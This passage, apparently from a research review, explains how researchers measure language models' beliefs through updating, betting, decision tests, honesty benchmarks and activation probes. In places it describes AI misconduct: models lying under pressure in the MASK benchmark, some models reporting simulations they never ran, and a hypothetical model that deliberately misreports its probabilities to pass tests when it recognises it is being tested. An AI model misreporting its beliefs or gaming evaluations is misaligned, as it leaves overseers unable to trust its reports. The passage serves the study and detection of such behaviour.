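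The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* compares the changes a model makes to its probabilities with the changes Bayes' theorem predicts. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely, at least before developers train them to be assistants. But the coefficient is a correlation, so a model whose changes were always half as large as they should be could still get a perfect score.

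*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures the *information processing gap*, which is the full distance between an updated belief and the posterior implied by the model's own answers. As Filbry and colleagues describe it, the method collects a model's prior probabilities for four hypotheses and its estimates of how likely the evidence would be under each. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the implied posterior. Some ways of having a model take in evidence came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut.

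The shortcuts often did better on the task. Suppose a model assigns two hypotheses equal probability and estimates that the evidence would appear 90% of the time under the first and 30% under the second. If the evidence appears, Bayes' rule gives the first hypothesis a probability of 75%. A model that answers 60% is inconsistent, but 60% is correct if the evidence would actually appear 45% of the time under the first hypothesis, rather than 90%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. For inferring what a model believes, an inconsistent update may therefore be its most trustworthy answer, and the stated likelihoods its least trustworthy.

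Filbry and colleagues tested models' ability to apply Bayes' rule separately from their knowledge of the world. They invented families of proteins and gave each model all the probabilities it needed, so there was one correct posterior. Without a reasoning mode, every model they tried was far from it. With reasoning, recent models were almost exact on the simpler version. The harder version required a simulation, and some models reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer. This is good evidence of mathematical skill, but the prompt supplied the probabilities, so the test provides little evidence about the model's own beliefs. Samanta (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that larger models were better at drawing conclusions from accumulating evidence, but this did not reliably improve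 their predictions.

### Scoring answers by other answers

*Peer prediction* compares several forecasters' answers instead of one forecaster's answers to several questions. Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, explain it with the puzzle of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can probably predict that others will say three, whereas those who say three don't expect anyone to say four. A researcher who can't solve the puzzle can therefore identify the better-informed person by checking who predicted the other's answer.

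In a version for language models, a third model tries to predict Bob's answer after reading Alice's, and Alice is rewarded according to how much her answer improves the prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that training with such a reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. The predicting model was about sixty times smaller.

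The theory assumes that the participants start from the same prior and reason as ideal Bayesians. It also gives Alice no reason to reveal something only she knows, since that won't help predict Bob's answers. If the participants collude, they can agree on answers that predict one another perfectly but are worthless. Qiu and colleagues suggest large, varied groups as a remedy but regard this as a heuristic.

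Shared errors have the same effect as collusion, even if the models haven't coordinated. If every model has learned from similar text that the circle turns three times, the answer "three" will predict the other models' answers and "four" will not. Forecasts would also support one another if several models had learned them from the same prediction market.

### From coherence to belief and back

A forecaster with no knowledge can satisfy seven of the ten rules in the table, including the negation rule, by answering 50% to every question. This strategy fails only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules, which would require, for example, that 0.5 × 0.5 equal 0.5. These three were among the rules that tracked accuracy best, perhaps because vague answers can't satisfy them.

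A model that passed all ten checks could still lack knowledge or sincerity. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly coherent. A model could also answer coherently in the role of someone whose views it doesn't share.

Incoherence also doesn't show that a model has no beliefs, since people have beliefs and often break the rules of probability. An early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), found that models' judgments deviated from these rules in systematic ways similar to people's. Models' repeated answers to the same question also varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Yamin and colleagues point out that someone can truthfully report beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution, and coherent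 reports can also differ from the beliefs that guide decisions.

Incoherent forecasts cannot all belong to one probability distribution. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an event and 60% to its opposite. If it has a single coherent belief about the event, at least one answer misstates that belief by 10 points or more. The model's probability for the event might be 60%, 40% or something in between, and the two answers alone aren't enough to tell which. But the model may not have a single belief. If it forms a new estimate in each conversation, both answers could accurately report its estimate at the time.

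## Inferring beliefs from decisions

Choices can reveal a belief that an answer leaves out or misstates. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that a degree of belief is how far someone is prepared to act on it, and he thought betting was a basically sound way to measure it. If someone will pay up to $0.70, but no more, for a ticket worth $1 if inflation exceeds 3%, they seem to think the chance of that is 70%. Ramsey recognised that the measurement is inexact, partly because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, and because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it.

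*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1954) derives probabilities from choices between bets with the same prize. A researcher might ask whether someone would rather win $100 if inflation exceeds 3% or $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. Because the prize is the same, its value doesn't affect the choice. If the person has no preference when 70 of the 100 balls are red, their degree of belief that inflation will exceed 3% is 70%. The method assumes that $100 is worth as much to them when inflation is high as when it is low.

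A language model has no obvious use for money, so researchers can either give it a goal and check whether it pursues that goal, or look for tests that work regardless of its preferences.

### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave seven models an explicit goal. Each model started with an imaginary $100 and could bet on either side of a market. Under one version of the goal it should simply maximise its expected money, which means staking everything on the side that looks underpriced. Under the other it should maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which calls for smaller bets. If the model gives an event a probability p and the market gives it a lower probability m, the ideal stake is

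share of capital = (p − m) / (1 − m).

With p at 70% and m at 45%, the model should bet about $45 of its $100 that the event will happen.

Most of the models could bet well when the probability was obvious. In a warm-up, the market priced heads on a fair coin at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 placed the ideal bet every time, and only the small model Gemma 2 ever chose the wrong side.

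The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus that had opened after the models' training cutoffs. Pal and colleagues recorded each model's confidence in one conversation and its bet in another. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side implied by its confidence, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Random bets would have matched about half the time, so random error can't explain the GPT models' result. The bets were also stable, since each model usually chose the same side under both versions of the goal.

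One possible cause is that the betting prompt showed the market's probability and the confidence prompt did not. A model might sensibly revise its forecast after seeing the view of at least 100 forecasters, but averaging its forecast with the market's would not reverse its bet. If the model's forecast is 70% and the market's is 45%, any average of the two is still above 45%, so the model should still bet on the event. The example in the prompt may have mattered more. In the version that Pal and colleagues print, the example trader's estimate is ten percentage points above the market's, and the trader bets on "yes". A model that followed the example too closely would bet on "yes" whatever its own forecast.

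Pal and colleagues also tested whether models looked up answers when they were unsure. They asked 400 trivia questions and offered a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. The test assumes only that a model should search more often when it is less confident, not that it should search below a particular level of confidence. Models usually did search more often when they were less confident, but the relation was weak, and in a few cases there was practically none. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were scored on whether they stood by their answers more often when they were more confident, with 1 meaning that they did so consistently. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

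Better-calibrated models did not reliably show closer agreement between confidence and action. The correlation averaged only 0.17 across the experiments, a rough estimate because there were so few models. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measures may be partly responsible, and that models may have no fixed confidence to measure.

Other experiments have had mixed results. When *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair odds on its own answers, the model offered 1:1 in 81% of cases, which implies only 50% confidence. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, the size of a model's bet helped indicate whether the bet was right. Bets of at least 40,000 imaginary coins were right about 99% of the time, while tiny bets were much less reliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found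 that models kept answering even when the penalty for a mistake was high. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. The models' stated confidence was often good enough to support such a rule, but they mostly failed to apply one.

### Separating bad beliefs from bad choices

A poor decision can come from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on the right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two by constructing problems in which they knew the correct probability and told the model the cost of each mistake. They then split the avoidable loss:

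total loss = loss from the reported belief + loss from not acting on it.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed problem has a loss of 4. If the probability of a problem is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for raising the alarm and 4p for staying silent, so the alarm is worth raising when p is above 20%. If the correct probability is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 with the alarm and 1.2 without it. Now suppose the model reports 10% but raises the alarm anyway. Acting on the report would have added 0.5 to the expected loss, so the first term is 0.5. The model didn't act on it, so the second term is −0.5 and the total is zero. The decision was optimal although the report was wrong, which suggests that the model based its decision on something better than the number it reported.

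When Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning reliably chose the right action, so its remaining errors of this kind were probably mismatches between its reports and its decisions, not mistakes in weighing the costs. Without reasoning, it chose the action implied by the supplied probability only 87–90% of the time, so some of its errors were probably mistakes in weighing the costs.

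They also trained models on each part of the task. Rewarding accurate probabilities did not necessarily lead to better decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but not the probabilities. A model could therefore make good decisions that its reported probabilities still explain poorly.

### Testing a belief without knowing the preferences

Outside such constructed problems, a researcher may know neither the right probability nor the model's preferences. Yamin and colleagues developed tests for this situation and applied them to medical diagnosis. They describe a patient and ask the model how likely the patient is to have a condition. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The researchers also know whether each patient has the condition.

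The *sufficiency* test checks whether the reported probability contains everything about the illness that the model used in its decision. Among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should then give no further information about who is ill:

P(ill | report and decision) = P(ill | report).

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 90 patients. It diagnoses 30 of them as ill, and 15 of those 30 are ill. Of the other 60, 12 are ill.

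| Decision | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the condition | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Does not diagnose it | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All patients | 90 | 27 | 30% |

The reported 30% is perfectly calibrated, since 27 of the 90 patients are ill. But the model's decisions separate a group at 50% risk from a group at 20%, so the report left out information about risk. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Using the decisions to predict 50% or 20% instead lowers the error to 0.19, a 9.5% reduction.

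The model's preferences can't produce this pattern if they depend only on the decision and whether the patient is ill. A cautious model would diagnose more of the 90 patients, and one reluctant to diagnose would diagnose fewer, but if the model had the same belief about all of them, the ones it diagnosed would be no more likely to be ill than the rest. The same is true of a model that chooses partly at random, since about 9 of 30 randomly selected patients would be ill.

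The *monotonicity* test checks whether the reported belief guides decisions. With two options, the model should become more likely to diagnose the condition as the reported probability rises, or at least no less likely. Declining complicates this, because a sensible model might decline most often at middling probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore score each option by how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, for example 0 for ruling out the condition, 0.5 for declining and 1 for diagnosing it.

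| Reported probability | Rules out | Declines | Diagnoses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.875 |

The average score rises with the reported probability, so these decisions pass, even though the share of declined cases goes up and then down. The researchers don't know the real scores, so they use a computer to search for a set of scores under which the average rises throughout. If there is none, no preferences of the permitted kind could explain the decisions.

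The tests apply to a broad class of *near-rational* agents. Such an agent chooses the probabilities q of its possible actions to maximise

Σ q(action) × expected value of the action − C(q),

where C is a penalty that can make it spread its choices or stay close to a habit. A standard agent that always picks the best action has no penalty. Other penalties give agents that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best, or that protect themselves against uncertainty about what they want.

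Every agent in this class that reports its belief truthfully passes both tests. Yamin and colleagues also proved that if a model passes both, there is an agent of this kind (allowing a slightly wider range of penalties) that really holds the reported beliefs and would produce exactly the same pattern of reports, decisions and illnesses. No further test of the same data could distinguish the model from that agent without an assumption about preferences.

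Neither test is enough alone. The model in the example could pass the monotonicity test by diagnosing more patients whenever it reported a higher probability, while leaving information out of its reports. A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would contain no information about illness. The weak form of monotonicity also allows decisions that don't depend on the report at all, so a strict increase is much better evidence that the belief guides the decisions.

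### Results for four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, as well as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task used 200 patient cases, and the researchers asked each model the questions five times.

A statistical test rejected sufficiency for all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained a conventional predictor to identify which patients were ill, with and without the language model's decision as an input. The table gives the reduction in squared error from adding the decision.

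| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9% | 18.4% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.9% | 6.3% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | 1.9% | −0.1% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 4.9% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 cases, and in one the extra information made the predictions slightly worse. A failure of sufficiency can therefore be real but too small to matter to someone using the reports. The average for GPT-5 with high reasoning is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 8.5%. Llama's reports left out much more information, and adjusting the reported probabilities to match how often patients were actually ill did not solve the problem.

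The monotonicity results were better. In nine of the 16 combinations, decisions moved strictly in the right direction as the reported probability rose. Six more were compatible with the weaker requirement, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it. The reported probabilities were usually informative about the models' decisions, even though they did not capture everything that influenced those decisions.

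Yamin and colleagues also used the law of iterated expectation to check whether the models' probabilities were coherent. All the models tended to violate it by more than a conventional statistical method did, and none was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the coherence test.

### Rounded and noisy reports

A sincere report can fail the sufficiency test because it is imprecise. Suppose a model believes some patients have a 26% chance of being ill and others a 34% chance. It reports both as 30%, but diagnoses only the patients it believes are above 30%. If its beliefs are accurate, 34% of the patients it diagnoses will be ill, compared with 26% of the rest. Its decisions then add information to its reports, which fail the test only because of rounding.

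Noise has the same effect. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the question about a patient, the reported probabilities typically had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. For a rough calculation, suppose the beliefs behind a report of 30% are normally distributed around it with that standard deviation, and the model diagnoses the half of the patients it considers more likely to be ill. The two halves would have average risks of about 38% and 22%, and knowing the decision would reduce the squared error by about 3%.

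Noise could therefore explain a good part of the 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. It is a less convincing explanation of Llama's 15.2%, and it doesn't fit GPT-5's result on heart disease, where repeated reports varied by only about 6 points but the decision reduced the error by 9.9%. A researcher could check whether noise is the cause by averaging many reports about each patient before applying the test. If it is, the extra information in the decisions should shrink as the number of reports grows.

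### One latent belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder build this imprecision into their method. If z is the model's latent belief, their equation for the stated probability is

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This is a distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of z. The larger φ is, the less the answers vary. For example, with z at 0.7 and φ at 20, the stated probabilities would average 70% and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

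For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)].

The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) equals −α/β, and β, which must be positive, determines how sharply the probability of a yes changes around that point. If that point is a belief of 20% and β is 2, a model with a belief of 10% says yes about 16% of the time, and one with a belief of 40% says yes about 88% of the time. The answers are modelled as independent given z, so they can be related only through the latent belief.

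Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three domains. The first was deciding whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third was predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case they collected 16 answers, each in a separate conversation. These were a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 decisions.

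They estimated the equations from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the probability and the two ratings, then predicted the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability and ratings. They measured success with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. The index was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of the nine models, and less capable models were much less predictable.

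The equations could also predict kinds of decisions they had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted them to two of the domains, leaving out one way of wording the decision, and then predicted decisions in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models. Neither a second latent number for each case nor more flexible curves brought a detectable improvement. This is good evidence that one number captures most of what the answers have in common.

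The stated probability was a good measure of that number. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on it alone with predictions based on all the available answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of all the answers together. For example, if all the answers gave a concordance of 0.96 and the stated probability alone gave 0.93, the share would be 0.43/0.46, or 93%, because chance is 0.5. Someone who wants to know what a capable model will do in such a task therefore usually only needs to ask it for a probability.

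The latent number may not be a belief. A simple medical risk calculator would also give consistent answers to all 16 questions, and few people would say it believes anything. The decisions also resemble requests for a probability, because 12 of the 13 include a threshold, the odds of a bet or how much worse one mistake is than another. The prompts tell the model to reason first, so it may work out a probability each time and compare it with those terms. Because each conversation starts afresh, consistent answers still require the model to reach similar estimates repeatedly. But they may be weaker evidence about decisions where nobody has spelled out the stakes.

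### Framing effects

Smolin and Wilder designed the 12 decisions to reveal *framing effects*, changes in a choice that come only from how someone describes it. Each of four thresholds appeared in three equivalent forms. For the kidney patients, a threshold of 20% looked like this:

- The model should recommend a test if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a case of the disease costs four times as much as testing a healthy patient.
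- A bet gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Under all three wordings, a model that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes when its probability reaches 20%. Weaker models often switched at different points depending on the wording, and many accepted the bet only at a higher probability. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions came closest to the instructed thresholds.

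A weaker model might say that an event is 60% likely and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model whose answers seem to conflict like this can still have a degree of belief. Its answers rise and fall together from case to case, but it does not convert the belief into numbers consistently. Risk aversion could also explain the refusal, since a cautious bettor may turn down a bet that is favourable on average.

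These results make it less likely that the gap Pal and colleagues found is a permanent feature of language models. They tested older models, which had to choose a side and a stake against a market price they hadn't seen when they stated their confidence. Smolin and Wilder's tasks were more uniform, which probably made consistency easier. A fair comparison would run the newer models on the original betting test, with the market price in both the confidence prompt and the betting prompt.

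### Variation between runs

Separate conversations create another difficulty, because the same model may reason its way to different conclusions in each. Smolin and Wilder measured this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they generated five passages of reasoning and then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the passages. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 points in total, the passages would account for about 7 points and the variation after a given passage for another 7. (Variances add up, while standard deviations do not.)

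Answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages, sometimes by a wide margin. It may therefore be more accurate to attribute some beliefs to a particular run and its reasoning than to the model in general.

A model's beliefs can differ between conversations, which is a problem for any test that takes the report from one and the decision from another. A model might report in one run that a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, then conclude in the next that the chance is 40% and diagnose the illness. It would have been sincere and reasonable in both runs, even though the report and the decision don't match. Asking for both in the same conversation would avoid this mismatch, but the model could then choose a decision to fit the probability it had reported. Smolin and Wilder's branching design is a useful compromise,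 because the report and the decision follow the same passage of reasoning but neither appears in the other's prompt.

### What a pass establishes

A model that passes the tests of Yamin and colleagues behaves on those tasks as some near-rational agent with the reported beliefs would. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the model holds those beliefs. A sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

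Such a model could halve every probability before reporting it. The reports would still contain all its information, and its decisions would still change consistently with them. It would diagnose a patient when it believed the probability of illness was 20% but reported 10%. To the researcher, the model would appear to put unusually high weight on avoiding missed illnesses. Yamin and colleagues' tests can therefore show that the reports put patients in the right order, but not that the probabilities themselves are right.

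Knowing the model's preferences would help, but asking the model for them is unreliable. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how models weighed different diagnostic mistakes, treating their stated probabilities as their beliefs. All the models evaluated had difficulty both describing the weights that best explained their decisions and adopting different weights when a prompt told them to.

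Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds provide a better check. If a model reported half the probability it believed but decided honestly, then when told to act at 20%, it would act once its reported probability reached 10%. In the strongest model, the estimated thresholds were close to the instructed ones, which counts against this kind of distortion. But the check would not detect a model that also made every decision as though its halved probabilities were true. Such a model would make worse decisions than its knowledge allowed, but it might have reason to do so if it recognised that it was being tested.

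### Elicited beliefs in a test of honesty

Tests for lying depend on measuring belief, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a client with something to hide. If the statement contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. A sincerely mistaken model gives the same wrong answer both times, and they count it as honest but inaccurate.

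Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes how researchers infer a model's beliefs about yes-or-no claims. They ask the direct question three times. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions once each, and if those answers are consistent with the earlier ones, they record a belief. Otherwise they record that the model has none. Researchers skip these steps for about a quarter of the examples in the private test set, because the prompt supplies the relevant facts.

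The ten models that Ren and colleagues highlight lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. These results date from early 2025, and the best models on the Scale Labs leaderboard now lie in about 4% of examples.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model's score can rise because it has no clear beliefs. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 examples and scores 60%. If its unpressured answers became so inconsistent that 20 of those lies no longer contradicted a recorded belief, its score would rise to 80%, even though its false statements would be the same. Scale Labs acknowledges this effect and reports that evasive answers and missing beliefs together account for roughly 25–35% of responses.

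The method also suits settled facts better than forecasts. A model that is 70% confident might answer "yes" to a direct question 70% of the time. It would then give the same answer three times in a row only 37% of the time, so the procedure would usually record no belief, even if the model had a stable one. For a forecast, researchers would need to compare stated probabilities and decide how large a change under pressure counts as a lie.

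Smolin and Wilder see their results as support for evaluations like MASK, since capable models seem to have beliefs that researchers can elicit and use to predict behaviour. But MASK also depends on the unpressured answers being sincere. If a model knew the truth but gave the same false answer with and without pressure, MASK would classify it as inaccurate but honest.

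## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

If a model gives the same false answer in every conversation, comparing its answers will not reveal whether it has better information, but examining its internal activity might. Anyone with a copy of a model can record every number it computes while producing an answer, which is far more than a psychologist can measure in a person.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and revises that list in a series of steps called *layers*. The numbers at each layer are the model's *activations*. Each layer updates a token's list using information from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final list for the last token.

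A *linear probe* multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total s into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose a token had only three activations, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and the probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. Then s would be 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.8, and the probe would give 69%.

To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements known to be true or false and records the activations. The researcher then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe assigns high probabilities to true statements and low probabilities to false ones. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples without generalizing, so the researcher has to test it on new statements.

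### Early probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes in this way and reported high accuracy. Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels, which confine a researcher to questions that someone can already answer. They paired each statement with its opposite and looked for a probe whose two readings, p and q, added up to 1. Since two readings of 50% would satisfy that rule, they also penalised indecision. The probe had to minimise

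(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while two readings of 0.5 give 0.25.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of both methods. Azaria and Mitchell's data had included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probe had some training on other negated sentences. The probes were therefore detecting something other than truth.

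The method of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute this to the many properties that behave much like truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, or being true and easy to check. A probe that detects one of these properties could satisfy the formula as well as one that detects the model's beliefs.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's remedy is to combine the four conditions for belief described earlier. The more fully an internal state meets them, the more it resembles a belief. Each condition needs a separate test.

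| Criterion | What a researcher would test |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the probe's readings are mostly right about settled facts that the model should know |
| Coherence | Whether the readings obey the rules of probability, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" |
| Uniformity | Whether a probe that works on one subject, such as cities, also works on others, such as plants |
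| Use | Whether changing the state changes the model's output as a change of belief would |

The accuracy test is hard to apply to forecasts because nobody knows the answers yet. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050" for this reason, although a model's beliefs about such claims would be the most interesting. A researcher could check a probe on settled facts and then apply it to forecasts, but this relies on uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. There is some evidence against uniformity even within one subject. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wordings.

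To test whether a model uses an internal representation, a researcher has to alter the model's activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should stop recommending the umbrella. But the change to expect depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model deceive someone as much as inform them.

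### The internal confidence of a forecaster

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied probes to forecasts. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight and required a short answer rather than a yes or no, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts included several news articles. The model reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. The prompt also explained the Brier score and told the model to maximise its reward, as the character in Jessica's dialogue suggested. The model was still overconfident, with an average confidence of about 50% and an accuracy of about 37%.

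The researchers trained probes to predict whether the model's answer would turn out to be correct. They tried all 36 layers, several points in the reasoning and three ways of combining the activations of many tokens. The simplest was an average, and the second was a weighted average in which the probe learned how much weight to give each token. The third recorded which activations tended to rise and fall together across the text. This third method gave the best results, at layer 21.

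They then compared this probe with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 answers to 302 new questions. They measured calibration with the *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the absolute gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They measured ranking with the *concordance index*, which here is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than an incorrect one. The table includes two larger models from the GLM family, which they used without further training.

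| Model | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

For the Eternis model, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The lower calibration error is less impressive because the probe was trained on thousands of outcomes, while the stated confidence was uncorrected. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. Someone with a record of past forecasts could have corrected this overconfidence without looking inside the model. Sarfati and colleagues made that kind of correction in a separate test on competition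 mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to give calibrated answers. The corrected stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, although the probe was still better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

The rankings for the GLM models are therefore more interesting, since relabelling the stated probabilities in this way cannot improve their order. Some of the probe's advantage might have come from answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning. After the researchers excluded such cases, the probe's lead was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the lead could be due to chance. At least in GLM-4.5-Air, the activations contained information, missing from the stated confidence, about which forecasts would be right.

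### When the forecast changes and the reasoning does not

A model's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Sarfati and colleagues tested this for the Eternis model by removing one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. For each of 1,303 removals, they compared the model's average stated probability over three runs with its average for the full prompt. They also compared the wording of the reasoning, allowing for how much it varied between runs of the same prompt.

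The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

Some of the 107 cases may not involve a hidden influence. If the probabilities from single runs had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, two averages of three runs would differ by more than 5 points about 35% of the time, even if the article had no effect. The 460 cases are also 35% of the total. That much variation is plausible, since Yamin and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about 10 points in medical forecasts. Comparing wording is also a crude way to detect a change in an argument, because one new sentence can reverse a conclusion.

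The model was much more open about misleading evidence. When the researchers inserted an invented article into the prompts for 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81%. It mentioned the article but did not adopt it on another 15%, and was influenced without mentioning it on only 2.5%. The two experiments' rates of concealment aren't comparable, because one measured changes in wording and the other checked whether the model mentioned the article.

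Sarfati and colleagues then checked whether a probe's reading moved with the stated forecast. It moved in the same direction in 84% of cases across both experiments, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. They call the probe a "lie detector", which seems too strong. A model can leave an article out of its explanation without saying anything it believes to be false, and the probe does not identify which article made the difference. Comparing the two forecasts already shows that the probability changed. The probe adds evidence that the model's internal state changed with it, which makes it less likely that the model produced the number at the last moment without regard to the rest of its processing.

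### Answers without reasoning

The researchers also made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. On the main test questions, this answer matched the model's most common answer with reasoning 67% of the time. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

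One test compared the model's leading answer before and after it reasoned. Reasoning corrected only 4% of the initially wrong answers and left 72% unchanged. Mostly it made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured. When the researchers skipped reasoning on questions where one answer was already clearly ahead, the model generated 30–47% less text with no measurable loss of accuracy.

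Sarfati and colleagues conclude that much of the forecast is fixed before the reasoning begins. Their result shows that the prompt is usually enough to produce the same forecast, but it doesn't quite show that the reasoning has no effect when the model writes it out. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill in their head and then on paper will usually get the same total, but the figure they write down may still come from the working on paper. To test whether the model's reasoning affects its forecast, a researcher could alter a crucial step and see whether the forecast follows the altered reasoning.

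### Information the model may not use

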